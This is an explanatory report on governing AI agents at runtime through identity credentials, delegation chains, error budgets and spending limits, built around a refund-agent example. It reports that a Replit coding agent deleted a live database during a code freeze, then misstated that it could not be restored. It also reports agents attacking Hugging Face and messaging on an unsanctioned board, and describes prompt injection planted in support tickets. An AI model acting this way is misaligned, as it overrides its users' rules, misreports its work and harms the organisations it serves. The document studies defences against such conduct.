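# Governing AI agents at runtime with identity, reliability and spending controls

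## What does it mean to govern an AI agent while it runs?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses a series of actions and carries them out through other software. It may read a customer's record, query a database, send an email or make a payment. Each such request to outside software is called a tool call. Runtime governance means checking, limiting and recording these actions while the agent operates. It comes between two more familiar activities, approving software before use and investigating the records after something goes wrong.

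One family of proposals for governing agents as they run combines three kinds of control: verifiable identity, reliability targets like those used by operators of large online services, and limits on money and other resources. Much of the literature consists of preprints (papers that circulate before peer review), and their authors often measure systems they built themselves. Some papers offer arguments but no measurements.

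### From model output to action

A language model by itself only produces text. An ordinary program turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. The program sends the model a task, a description of the available tools and the history so far. The model returns text, which may contain a request in a fixed format, such as the name of an order-lookup tool and an order number. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. The loop continues until the model returns a final answer or the program stops it.

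The model, then, never touches the database. Other software can always refuse or change the action between the request and its execution. An enforcement point is a place in the system where this is possible.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (*Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, 2026) call an agent's sequence of model calls and tool calls an execution path. A customer service agent might retrieve a support ticket, look up the account, draft a reply, check it against a policy and send it. On another run of the same task, it might skip the policy check or look up a second account. The paths they have seen range from a few steps to thousands, and the output of an early step becomes part of the input to later ones.

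Approving a conventional program in advance works reasonably well because the program follows steps that somebody wrote down. With agents, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) write in *The CASE Framework*, "certifying the artifact no longer certifies the behavior". Kaptein and colleagues give five reasons for this. The same task can produce different paths, the model picks its tools as it goes, and the number of steps varies. Some agents can also write and run code, so an agent might bypass the email tool its operator monitors by writing its own function for sending email (most agents in companies could not do this freely when Kaptein's paper appeared in March 2026). Finally, agents hand work to other agents, and two of them can jointly break a rule that neither broke alone. The number of possible paths grows quickly. An agent with ten tools that calls one at each of eight steps can follow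 100 million different sequences, even before counting differences in what each call contains.

Advance approval is still useful. It lets a company limit what an agent may do and estimate its average quality on cases that resemble the test cases. For example, the company can withhold the email tool and know that the agent will not send email through it. It can also run the agent on a thousand old cases and learn roughly how often it gets them right. But approval cannot establish what the agent will do within its limits on a case nobody has tried.

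A fixed boundary works less well when every step is permissible on its own. An agent's job may include reading confidential financial data and emailing reports to people outside the company, but sending a report after reading the data may leak it. Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a policy as a function that takes the agent's identity, its path so far, the proposed next action and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the action would violate the rule. Conventional access control is the special case that ignores the path. It can forbid email altogether, but in its usual form it cannot forbid email only after the agent has read confidential data. The paper gives a reason to check actions as they happen, but it reports no experiments, so it does not show how well such checks work.

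Cruz (2026) argues in *AI Runtime Infrastructure* that a company can't rely on logging everything and reviewing it later, because once an agent has reached a state from which it cannot recover, the log shows the operator what happened but doesn't fix anything.

### A rule that nothing enforced

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

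Lemkin had stated the rule clearly, with eleven warnings in capital letters according to SaaStr's account. But the warnings were text in the model's input, which makes a forbidden action less likely but cannot block it. The agent also had direct access to the live data, because the application used a single database for both testing and real customers. In a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), Lemkin concluded that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in applications of this kind.

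The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did restore it. The agent also explained its conduct by saying that it had panicked on seeing empty query results. This explanation is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because it came from the same model that had just been wrong about the backups.

Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the main one, that an agent in development had deleted production data. The Stack, a technology publication, considered the affair largely a social media storm. That is a fair judgement of the size of the loss, since the data was recovered, but the design was weak whether or not the backups worked.

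Replit began automatically separating the development database from the production database, which Masad said was "to prevent this categorically". Replit's documentation now describes the agent's sessions as connected to the development database. An agent in such a session can still ruin a day's work, but its connection no longer reaches the customers' records. Replit had replaced a request to the agent with a limit on what it could reach. That limit covers only data, and SaaStr pointed out that Replit's other new feature, a mode for planning without touching the code, still did not seem to enforce a true freeze.

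Later incidents have involved far more agents. METR, an AI research institute, found that roughly 700 agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face over six days in July 2026, while about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had asked METR and a second firm, Redwood Research, for the analysis and limited it to the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

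### Who is acting, how often it errs, how much it uses

Identity controls establish who is acting and with what authority. An action's principal is the person, organisation or program on whose authority it is taken. If a manager authorises one agent and that agent authorises another, a delegation chain connects the second agent's actions to the manager.

Reliability controls concern how often the agent goes wrong. The operator measures a service-level indicator, which is a rate of good behaviour, such as the share of refund decisions that were correct. A service-level objective is a target for that rate over a stated period, and the error budget is the number of failures the target allows.

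Spending controls limit how much the agent may use. A spending budget sets that limit in money, calls, time or tokens, which are the fragments of text that model providers usually charge for.

However good one control is, the others are still needed. Besides the deletion, Lemkin found that the Replit agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. Nobody had to ask which agent had done it, and a check of its credentials would have found nothing wrong, since writing data was part of its job. Identity checks can establish which agent acted and whether it was allowed to, but not whether it acted correctly.

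The same project shows how good work can cost too much. Three and a half days in, Lemkin was still delighted with the tool when he discovered $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan. At that rate he expected to spend about $8,000 a month, and The Register quotes him as "not even mad about it". His delight doesn't measure the agent's reliability, and it was gone by the next day. But a high rate of correct results would not have reduced the bill, because an agent can finish every task correctly and still make ten times as many model calls as the tasks are worth.

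Kaptein and colleagues describe a cheap action that nobody authorised. A customer service agent retrieves a support ticket in which an outsider has planted instructions, follows them and discloses account data. Reading a ticket and answering a query cost almost nothing, so no plausible spending budget would prevent the disclosure. An error rate would help little, because it would record the disclosure only afterwards, as one bad case among thousands. The operator needs to check whether the person who wrote the instructions had any authority to give them.

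Even together, identity, reliability and spending controls can stop a payment but do not improve the reasoning that led the model to propose it. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, states that his design governs delegated action and not the model's behaviour.

### Where the controls come from

All three kinds of control are older than AI agents. Identity controls go back to work on shared computers. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and hence "the unit of accountability". In its airline example, reservation staff may make and cancel bookings, while boarding staff may also print the passenger list for a flight. The airline may want to keep that list from reservation staff so that a police request for it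 reaches the right level of management.

Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles recur throughout the writing on AI agents. Least privilege holds that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Complete mediation, as *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* reproduces it, is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". The code freeze at Replit met neither principle, because the agent had access it did not need and nothing checked its commands against the freeze. Tallam keeps both principles but extends the second, so that the system checks every step of the agent's loop as well as every access to a record. His reason is that the danger often lies in a combination of permitted actions, which would pass if each access were checked separately.

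The reliability controls come from site reliability engineering, which grew up around large online services in the 2000s. Its practitioners accept that a big system will sometimes fail, so they decide beforehand how much failure is tolerable. This allowance is called the error budget, and how much of it remains guides how much risk they take. Telukunta and colleagues propose extending the error budget from availability to the quality of decisions, which takes the operator more work to measure. A failing web server usually returns an error code that software can count, but a wrong refund looks just like a right one until somebody checks it.

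Spending controls grew out of resource quotas. Operating systems have long let administrators cap the storage, memory and processor time that one user's programs may take, and the schedulers that run programs in today's data centres limit retries and elapsed time. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) apply the idea to agents. The operator declares a ceiling before the run, and the surrounding software enforces it both during and between attempts. When they examined their own work, they found six cases in which they had declared a limit in a readable place but nothing enforced it. This is the same failure as in the code freeze, even though the project was built to enforce limits. Their account is easier to believe because it reflects badly on their own system.

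### A refund agent

The example of an invented retailer shows how the controls affect one another. The retailer uses an agent to decide refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message and the order, asks a second agent to check with the courier whether the parcel arrived, and pays the refund, declines it, or sends the case to a member of staff. Sending a proposed action to a human for a decision is called escalation. The example uses round figures to keep the arithmetic simple.

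| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Copies of the refund agent running | 40 |
| Decisions per month, all copies together | 10,000 |
| Largest refund the agent may pay | $200 |
| Average refund | $40 |
| Decisions that must be correct | 99% |
| Model use per case | at most $2.00 |
| Refunds per day, all copies together | at most $20,000 |

If a person spent three minutes approving each refund, the retailer's 10,000 monthly decisions would take 500 hours, or roughly three full-time employees. People who approve hundreds of near-identical requests a week also tend to stop reading them. The retailer would do better to reserve its staff for the cases that need them, so software must decide which cases those are.

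The $200 limit and the second agent's permissions are both matters of authority. The second agent needs to read courier records but not to pay anyone, so under least privilege it should be unable to make payments.

The 99% target allows 100 wrong decisions a month across all copies. The $2.00 limit caps spending on model use at $20,000 a month. The $20,000 a day in refunds is the same figure by coincidence, and is money the agent gives away rather than a cost of running it.

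On an ordinary day the retailer stays well below the daily ceiling. Even if all of its roughly 333 decisions ended in an average refund, the total would be about $13,300. But 101 refunds of $200 would exceed the ceiling, and 40 copies of the agent could pay that many in a morning at two or three each. Each refund might be within the agent's authority, correct on the evidence and cheap to process, and each copy's records would show only two or three ordinary cases. The daily ceiling therefore works only if refunds from all 40 copies count toward the same running total.

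## How can a system tell which agent is acting and on whose authority?

Suppose the retailer's payment service receives a request to refund $180 on order 4471. Before paying, the service has to determine which agent sent the request (identification), whether the sender really is that agent (authentication), and whether that agent is allowed to make the payment (authorisation). Afterwards, somebody may want to know who is responsible for the payment (attribution). Security engineers treat these as four separate jobs.

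Identification gives each agent a unique name, such as "refund agent 17" for one of the retailer's 40 copies. Authentication checks whether a sender is the agent it claims to be. Authorisation checks whether the sender's permissions allow the proposed action. Attribution links a finished action to the person or organisation responsible for it, perhaps weeks later, when copy 17 no longer exists.

Getting one of these right does little for the others. If all 40 copies share a password, the payment service can confirm that a refund agent sent the request, but nobody can find out which copy it was. If a manager lends the agent her own login, the records will show that she paid the refund herself. Lending logins to agents has quickly become common, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An agent that runs on an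 employee's laptop under the employee's account causes the same confusion, and it can also do everything the employee can. NIST wants every agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, with a firm link to the user or system that operates it.

### From start-up to revocation

A credential is data that a program presents to support a claim about itself. A good one for an agent lasts minutes rather than months. When copy 17 starts, the program around the model generates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key and sends the public key to an issuing service. The service checks with the computing platform which software is running, on which machine and under which account, so the retailer doesn't have to leave a lasting secret, such as a password, on the machine. If the details match a registered agent, the service signs a short document containing the agent's name, its public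 key and an expiry time, such as 15 minutes later. The private key should stay out of the model's input, because anything in the input can appear in the output.

The agent then has to show that the credential belongs to it. Many systems skip this step and use bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use. NIST notes that these tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. A method called DPoP, for "demonstrating proof of possession", makes a stolen token much less useful. With each request, the agent signs a small statement containing the address it is calling, the time and a number it never reuses. The receiving service checks the signature against the public key that goes with the token, and a thief who copied only the token can't produce a valid signature. DPoP does not help once an attacker controls the agent, because the agent will then sign the attacker's requests.

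So far copy 17 has proved its name but not its authority to pay refunds. To pay one, it sends an authorisation server its own credential and evidence that the manager has delegated refunds to it, and asks for a new token in exchange. That token might allow one refund of at most $180 on order 4471, at the payment service, within the next two minutes. The delivery checker, the retailer's second agent, would receive a different token that only lets it view order 4471. Cloud providers already offer parts of this. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents a token that carries a user's details to other services, so they can apply the user's permissions without the agent ever holding the user's credentials.

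Revocation, the withdrawal of a credential before it expires, is harder. A service can usually verify a signed token without contacting the issuer, which makes checking fast but leaves the service unable to tell whether the token has been withdrawn. The issuer can send out lists of withdrawn tokens, require services to check with it each time a token is used, or wait for tokens to expire.

Waiting for a token to expire is simple, but software can do a lot in 15 minutes. A hijacked copy that paid out $200 every ten seconds would give away $18,000 in that time, still under the retailer's daily ceiling of $20,000. With a two-minute token, it would give away $2,400. A token for one named order limits the loss to that order, although the hijacked copy could keep requesting new tokens until the authorisation server refused.

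### Who vouches for the agent?

Three groups of standards cover different parts of this process. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, gives names and credentials to running programs, which engineers call workloads. OAuth 2.0 is the standard that apps use to request permission to, for example, read your calendar, and its token-exchange extension handles the swap described above. A decentralised identifier is a name that its owner can create without a central registrar and prove control of with a key. It is usually used with verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about whoever holds that key.

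| | SPIFFE | OAuth and token exchange | Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the agent? | The organisation's issuing service, after inspecting the running program | An authorisation server, relying on a user's consent or a company policy | Whoever signed the credential, such as an employer or a registry |
| What does the agent prove? | That it is a particular registered program | That it holds a token for certain actions on somebody's behalf | That it controls a key about which the signer has made a statement |
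| What happens between organisations? | Each must accept the other's issuing keys | The receiving side must accept the other side's tokens or issue its own | Anyone can check the signature, but must decide whether to believe the signer |

Inside one company, SPIFFE meets most of the retailer's needs for identification and authentication. But a SPIFFE name grants no permissions, and the courier company has no reason to accept the retailer's names unless the two companies have agreed on this beforehand.

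The usual complaint about OAuth is that it identifies the registered application, not the agent inside it that makes the decisions. Sharif (2026) writes in *Agent Identity Framework* that "OAuth authenticates the container". The log then shows the application rather than the running copy, and revoking access cuts off every copy at once. This is a fair description of a system in which 40 copies share one registration. Sharif also objects that OAuth permissions are fixed at registration while an agent chooses its actions as it goes, but this overstates the problem. NIST points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets a program request permission for a particular transaction. A company can also combine OAuth with SPIFFE names for the individual copies. The remaining gap is largest where the agent and the service belong to different organisations.

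Verifiable credentials suit that situation better. The retailer could sign a statement that its delivery checker may ask about the retailer's parcels, and the courier could verify it without connecting to the retailer's systems. But anyone can create any number of decentralised identifiers, so the courier has to judge the statement by who signed it. *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026), from the consultancy Forrester, describes these identifiers as the nearest thing to a portable identity for agents. It also reports that adoption was at an early stage and mostly between organisations rather than inside them.

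Practice is far behind all three. In April 2026 Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting language models to outside tools. By his count, 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, no signed messages and no protection against replayed requests. His draft refers readers to a security add-on for the protocol that supplies these features. The figure does not measure how many servers were broken into, and some of the servers without these features may have little worth protecting, but an agent that connects to one cannot confirm where an answer came from.

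### Authority along a delegation chain

Token exchange can narrow an agent's authority, depending on how the authorisation server is configured. Tallam points out that a program may request and receive wider permissions than an earlier agent in the chain held. The token-exchange standard lets a token list the earlier agents, but it requires services to base their decisions only on the token's main subject and the current agent.

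Tallam's five-plane architecture instead uses what he calls a composite principal, an ordered list of the delegation chain from the person who started the task to the agent now trying to act. Each link contains a name, the permissions held when the delegation took place, the time and a duration. The delegator signs the link, so an agent cannot remove a restriction without forging a signature.

Two rules then determine what the last agent may do. The first is attenuation: each set of permissions must lie within the one before it. If *K*₀ is the manager's set, *K*₁ the refund agent's and *K*₂ the delivery checker's, then *K*₂ ⊆ *K*₁ ⊆ *K*₀. The other rule defines effective authority, *K*\*, as whatever unexpired permissions all the links have in common:

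*K*\* = *K*₀′ ∩ *K*₁′ ∩ *K*₂′

The prime marks a set from which the system has removed everything that has expired. At the retailer the calculation looks like this:

| Link | Permissions in the link | Effective authority of a chain ending here |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Refunds to $500, view orders | Refunds to $500, view orders |
| Refund agent | Refunds to $200, view orders | Refunds to $200, view orders |
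| Delivery checker | View orders | View orders |

The manager can refund $500, but the refund agent acting for her cannot pay a $350 refund. The delivery checker cannot refund anything, even though its authority also comes from her. Suppose the checker also works for the returns department, where it can refund $1,000. A system that checked only the most recent caller might let the checker use that permission here. Checking the whole delegation chain prevents this, because neither the manager nor the refund agent passed that permission on to the checker.

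The calculation in the table is easy to program incorrectly. Tallam defines a permission as a combination of a resource, an operation, constraints and an expiry time. If a program compares these combinations literally, "refunds to $500" and "refunds to $200" are different items. When one list contains the first and the other contains the second, their intersection contains neither, so the refund agent can't pay any refunds. The calculation is correct only if each permission stands for all the actions it allows, so that every refund up to $200 also counts as a refund up to $500.

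The intersection is needed to enforce expiry times, even when every step narrows the permissions and the last set is already the smallest. Tallam requires that a delegated permission last no longer than the one it came from, and he defines its lifetime as a duration. Suppose the manager's link starts at 9:00 and lasts 60 minutes, and the refund agent delegates to the checker at 9:50 for 30 minutes. The rule permits this because 30 is less than 60, but the checker's permission would run until 10:20. The intersection ends it at 10:00, when the manager's link expires.

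Tallam tested his own implementation with simulated agents on 5,000 randomly generated chains of up to six links. The program computed the right intersection every time and rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission that the delegator lacked. This is good evidence that the code follows the definition, but the tests didn't examine whether people will set sensible limits. If somebody types $5,000 instead of $500 into the manager's permissions, the program will use the wrong limit when it computes permissions further down the chain.

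Delegation must also pass on the conditions attached to permissions. If the retailer requires staff to approve refunds above $100, a sub-agent must inherit that requirement, or the refund agent could avoid it by delegating. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) therefore require that a sub-agent's conditions be at least as strict as its caller's, including conditions on approvals, memory and spending. They regard identity as necessary but far from sufficient, and most of their rules apply only after authentication succeeds.

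### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the confused deputy problem in 1988 with an example of a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The write succeeded because the compiler had permission, and nothing in the system checked whether the user who chose the file name had it too.

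An AI agent is an obvious candidate for this role because it holds permissions and takes instructions from many kinds of text. Tallam argues that attenuation "forecloses" the problem, and he is right about one version of it. Suppose a trainee with a $50 limit asks the refund agent to pay $150. A payment service that checks only the agent's limit of $200 will pay. If the chain includes the trainee, the effective limit is $50 and the payment fails.

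Now suppose a customer writes that company policy requires an immediate refund of $150, and the agent treats the claim as true. The check passes because the chain runs from the manager to the refund agent, and both are allowed to pay $150. Adding the customer to the chain would not help. Customers have no authority to approve refunds, so the intersection of permissions would not include refunds and the agent could never pay one. The chain records only delegations of authority, so it can't represent a customer's message, which is a request.

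Attenuation thus limits what a deceived agent can do, but it doesn't prevent the deception. Tallam concedes this in his more detailed discussion, where he says the system blocks a planted instruction if it requires authority that the chain lacks. The retailer can block more of these instructions by writing narrower permissions. If a token allows a refund only on order 4471 and only to the card that paid for it, a dishonest customer may still get an undeserved refund on her own order, but she can't collect one on somebody else's.

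A system can go further by tracking which text influenced which action. Tallam cites CaMeL, a defence that works out the steps of a task from the trusted request, so that untrusted data cannot redirect them. He reports that agents with this defence completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a security benchmark with simulated email, banking and travel bookings, against 84% without it. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST holds that stopping a confused deputy requires four things together: delegation, least privilege, access decisions that are always the same for the same inputs, and a separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try.

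### Copied, short-lived and altered agents

Most identity systems assume that each person has only one body, but software can run as several copies at once. In Sharif's framework, two running instances of the same agent always have different identities, and the retailer can achieve this by having each of its 40 copies generate its own keys at start-up. It is harder to deal with somebody who copies a running agent together with its private key, because both copies can then sign anything and no signature check can tell them apart. Hardware that never releases the private key prevents this kind of copying. Without such hardware, a short expiry time limits the damage.

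Even with 40 properly distinct identities, the system still needs a shared running total for refunds, because the intersection applies to only one action at a time. That total must also persist when an agent changes its name.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) add that agents can split into different versions or merge with one another, and they want identity systems to record these changes. Merging does not fit Tallam's model well, because his chain is a single line and a merged agent has two parents. A cautious system would give the merged agent only the permissions that both parents held, since giving it every permission that either held would make it more powerful than either parent.

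Hadfield and colleagues also want a scheme that works for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or for 20 years. A short-lived agent's credential can remain usable after the agent has gone. If the delivery checker runs for five seconds with a one-hour token, the token remains usable for another 59 minutes and 55 seconds. NIST remarks that companies commonly deploy short-lived agents without realising that the credentials should be equally short-lived. The records, however, have to last. NCCoE, a NIST centre for practical cybersecurity, asks in its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) whether the data that identifies an agent should be fixed or should last only as long as a task. The retailer needs a permanent name for the delivery checker and its owner, and a new name for every run. One run per refund decision makes 10,000 new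 names a month, which is a small log for an online shop.

A harder case is when the retailer's supplier replaces the model behind the refund agent. The agent's name, keys and permissions stay the same, and every signature still verifies, but the agent may now decide cases differently. Forrester counts the model, tools, cost ceilings and behavioural constraints as parts of an agent's identity, and found no mature standard for transferring that description between systems. Hadfield and colleagues propose an "agent bill of materials" that lists the underlying models and the tests they have been through.

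The retailer could put a digital fingerprint of the agent's configuration into each credential and refuse to issue new credentials when the fingerprint changes without approval. This works well for a model that runs on the retailer's own machines, because the fingerprint can cover the model file itself. When a supplier runs the model, the retailer has to rely on the supplier's claim about the version. Sharif distinguishes evidence, which anyone can verify, from attestation, which is somebody's claim. A supplier's version number is attestation even if it is signed.

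### Revocation with a payment in the queue

Suppose the retailer adds a payment agent, and the refund agent sends it approved refunds. At 10:00 the refund agent places a $150 refund in the payment agent's queue, under a delegation that expires at 10:15. At 10:02 the manager notices that the refund agent has been approving refunds that make no sense and withdraws its authority. At 10:05 the refund reaches the front of the queue.

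Under Tallam's definition, the refund goes through, because each link records the permissions the delegator held at the time of delegation, regardless of later gains or losses. Ignoring gains makes sense. If the refund agent's limit rises to $400 at 10:03, nobody has decided that the payment agent should benefit. But a system that also ignores losses cannot revoke a permission before it expires. It would be better for the system to allow only what both the recorded and the current permissions allow, and to check this just before the money leaves rather than when the refund enters the queue.

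Tallam's architecture could accommodate this, because it allows the system to narrow a chain while the agents are running and requires the change to reach every enforcement point. The payment service must then look up the current state of every link before it pays, which is slower than checking a signed token locally and makes the service depend on the lookup. That seems worthwhile for a $150 payment, but if an agent is only viewing an order, the retailer could reasonably wait for the permission to expire.

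Logging the manager out would achieve nothing because, as Sharif notes, an agent's authority does not depend on a user's session. Disconnecting the machine that runs the refund agent would not be enough either, because the refund is now in somebody else's queue. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop in May also said that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to many connected services. The workshop report lists credential revocation among the areas that need more attention.

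### How much should strangers learn?

Within the retailer, there is little reason to hide which agent did what, because the company owns the agents and complete records help customers who have complaints. Privacy matters more when people send their own agents out to shop, book appointments or ask about symptoms. Websites could assemble a detailed account of a person's life if every agent carried its owner's name, but someone harmed by an unnamed agent might have no one to pursue. Investigators eventually traced the agents that attacked Hugging Face back to OpenAI, but Hadfield and colleagues expect attackers who conceal their activity to be harder to find.

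Their proposal, from an August 2026 workshop of 25 specialists, works rather like a licence plate. The agent's owner registers with a third party and receives a pseudonymous identifier for the agent. A shop that sees the identifier learns that a person is responsible for the agent, but not who. The identifiers are "pairwise", which normally means that each relationship gets a different one, so two shops cannot match their records. The shop may ignore the identifier, confirm that it is valid, or ask the registry for particular facts, such as what the agent is allowed to buy. A neutral party can hold the owner's name in escrow and release it only through legal process after the agent has caused harm.

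This division of knowledge is sensible, but it shifts most of the difficulty to the registry. Whoever runs the registry can link people to their agents, and perhaps to the businesses that ask about them, which makes it attractive to thieves and governments. Pseudonyms also protect less than they seem to, because an agent that orders shoes has to supply a delivery address. Checking is optional, so a malicious agent will look for places that don't check. The proposal partly addresses this by requiring more identification for riskier acts, such as opening a bank account or renting AI chips. Nobody has yet reported a trial of the whole arrangement.

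### The state of the standards in November 2026

Many of the standards and guidelines covered in this section are final. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has published OAuth 2.0, token exchange, DPoP and Rich Authorization Requests. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

Work on carrying identity and authority through long chains is less advanced. NIST describes two efforts as emerging standards. WIMSE, which has its own IETF working group, covers workload identity across multiple systems. The other covers using a signed identity statement from one system to obtain a token in another. A third specification, Transaction Tokens, came out of the OAuth working group and is meant to carry the details of a request along a chain of people and agents so that authority narrows as it is passed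 along.

Sharif's framework, by contrast, is an individual submission, posted by one person and not adopted by any working group. The version of 26 August 2026 is informational, defines no protocol and will expire on 27 February 2027 unless he renews it. The IETF says such drafts should be cited only as work in progress. Sharif's distinctions are still useful, but a supplier's claim to comply with an "IETF agent identity standard" means very little if it rests on this draft.

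NIST's project on agent identity has so far produced documents but no demonstration. Its concept paper appeared in February 2026 and drew about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. More respondents favoured extending existing standards to cover agents than creating new ones. NIST then published a post in August and a summary of the comments. On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles, under which each agent has its own identity, access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and a record of its actions that it cannot alter.

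In mid-November, NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invited comments and called the project "potential" ("SI", for super intelligence, is the term US federal agencies must now use for AI). The announcement for a 10 November talk by NIST's digital identity lead, Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, was a little firmer, describing a planned project to demonstrate how agents identify themselves and obtain permission. NIST intends to run demonstrations for companies and consumers, then publish a practice guide. It acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully satisfy all ten of its principles.

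## How can an agent's error rate decide how much it may do alone?

Even when refund agent 17 has proved its identity and its authority to pay $180, the customer may not be owed the money. With reliability controls, the retailer measures how often the agent decides wrongly and gives it less freedom as errors add up.

### Indicators, objectives and error budgets

The refund agent's service-level indicator (SLI) is the share of its decisions that are correct, and its service-level objective (SLO) is 99% in a calendar month. A service-level agreement is a promise to someone else to meet such a target, usually with a penalty for missing it.

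Telukunta and colleagues calculate the error budget for an agent's decisions with this formula:

*B* = (1 − SLO) × *N*

*B* is the number of errors allowed and *N* is the number of decisions in the period. The retailer's refund agent makes 10,000 decisions a month, so a 99% target allows (1 − 0.99) × 10,000 = 100 errors. A 99.9% target would allow ten.

The error budget is useful mainly because the retailer sets it in advance. Otherwise, a manager who wants more automation and a colleague who has just calmed an angry customer will have the same argument after every mistake. If the monthly budget is 100 errors, the retailer doesn't need to act on 40 errors by the middle of the month, but it does need to act on 90.

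How quickly the errors arrive also matters. The burn rate is the share of the error budget used so far divided by the share of the period that has passed. At a steady burn rate of 1, the agent uses up its budget just as the period ends. If it makes 50 of its 100 permitted errors in the first five days of a 30-day month, it has used half its budget in a sixth of the time, so its burn rate is 3. If it had taken 25 days to make those 50 errors, its burn rate would be 0.6.

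### A schedule for the refund agent

Telukunta and colleagues let the remaining error budget control the agent's autonomy:

*a*(*t*) = *g*(*B*remaining(*t*))

Here *a*(*t*) is how much the agent may do alone at time *t*, and *g* is any function that never decreases as the remaining error budget grows. Autonomy therefore never rises while the budget falls. The agent may do more alone while plenty of the budget remains, needs human review for more of its actions as errors accumulate, and gains no further autonomy once the budget has run out.

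Their paper doesn't test this rule, since its three empirical studies cover past incidents, available tools and company practice. It also doesn't specify *g*, so even a function that always returned the same level of autonomy would satisfy the definition. To use the rule, the operator has to write a schedule of autonomy levels.

Suppose that 10% of the retailer's claims are for more than $100 and 40% are for more than $25. If staff spend three minutes on each claim they review, one possible schedule looks like this:

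| Errors left out of 100 | Agent decides alone | Staff review | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 100 | Claims up to $200 | None | None |
| 26 to 50 | Claims up to $100 | 10% of claims | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1 to 25 | Claims up to $25 | 40% of claims | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 0 | Nothing | All claims | 16 hours 40 minutes |

Suppose a model update raises the error rate to 3%, or ten errors a day. Assume errors are equally common in claims of every size and staff catch every error they review. The agent makes its first 50 errors in five days. It then makes nine a day while staff handle the largest claims, and six a day after the next cut, so the error budget runs out on day 12. Without the two middle steps, it would have run out on day 10. The delay is short because most claims are small. The steps have a larger effect on the retailer's losses, since staff catch every wrong decision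 on a claim above $100 after day 5.

A rule based on the burn rate would react sooner. At the target rate, the retailer expects 3.3 errors a day and would see ten or more on only about one day in 400. Ten errors on the first day would therefore be good grounds for reducing what the agent may do alone, if someone knew about them that day.

The retailer also has to decide what *N* counts. If *N* counts only the cases the agent decides alone, moving work to staff shrinks the error budget, because 6,000 such decisions allow 60 errors instead of 100. If the error budget resets on the first of the month, a failing agent regains its full powers overnight, which a rolling 30-day window prevents.

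Once staff must approve every action, the agent can make no unsupervised errors, so a low count of them is no longer evidence that it has improved. To check for improvement, the retailer can compare the agent's proposals with staff's own decisions. This works best if staff decide before they see the proposal, since otherwise they may just agree with it.

### Breakers, retries and deliberate faults

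An error budget works over weeks, but a circuit breaker can halt a class of actions within minutes, after a set pattern of failures. Suppose the courier's system starts returning "no record" for every parcel, and the refund agent treats them all as undelivered. The retailer could set a breaker to halt refunds for missing parcels when 10 of the last 50 lookups have found no record. After ten minutes, the breaker would allow one test lookup and resume refunds if it worked.

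This breaker counts events that software can detect, so nobody has to judge whether a refund was right. The drawback is that customers with genuine claims have to wait too. An oversensitive breaker causes many false denials, which are legitimate actions that the controls block.

Telukunta and colleagues propose using breakers to isolate a single agent that violates a fixed rule, and also to cut connections between agents. For the connections, they define *k* as the average number of further failures that one failure causes. If *k* is 0.5, each original failure leads to two failures on average, including itself. If *k* is 0.9, the average is ten, and if *k* is 1 or more, the average has no limit. They want to keep *k* below 1 even under the worst load.

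A circuit breaker can also move a failure elsewhere. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant agent whose evening digest failed two days in a row. A circuit breaker had cut off the main model provider, as intended. The daytime jobs then used up the free quota at the fallback provider, leaving none for the evening. The alert read only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", because each program along the way had dropped part of the explanation.

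Retries suit failures that go away by themselves. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o on 20 simulated tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Many of the 1,280 runs included artificial faults in the tools. A simple agent design called ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, recovered from 38 of 47 faults. Reflexion, which adds a step for reflecting on failures, recovered from 35 of 52.

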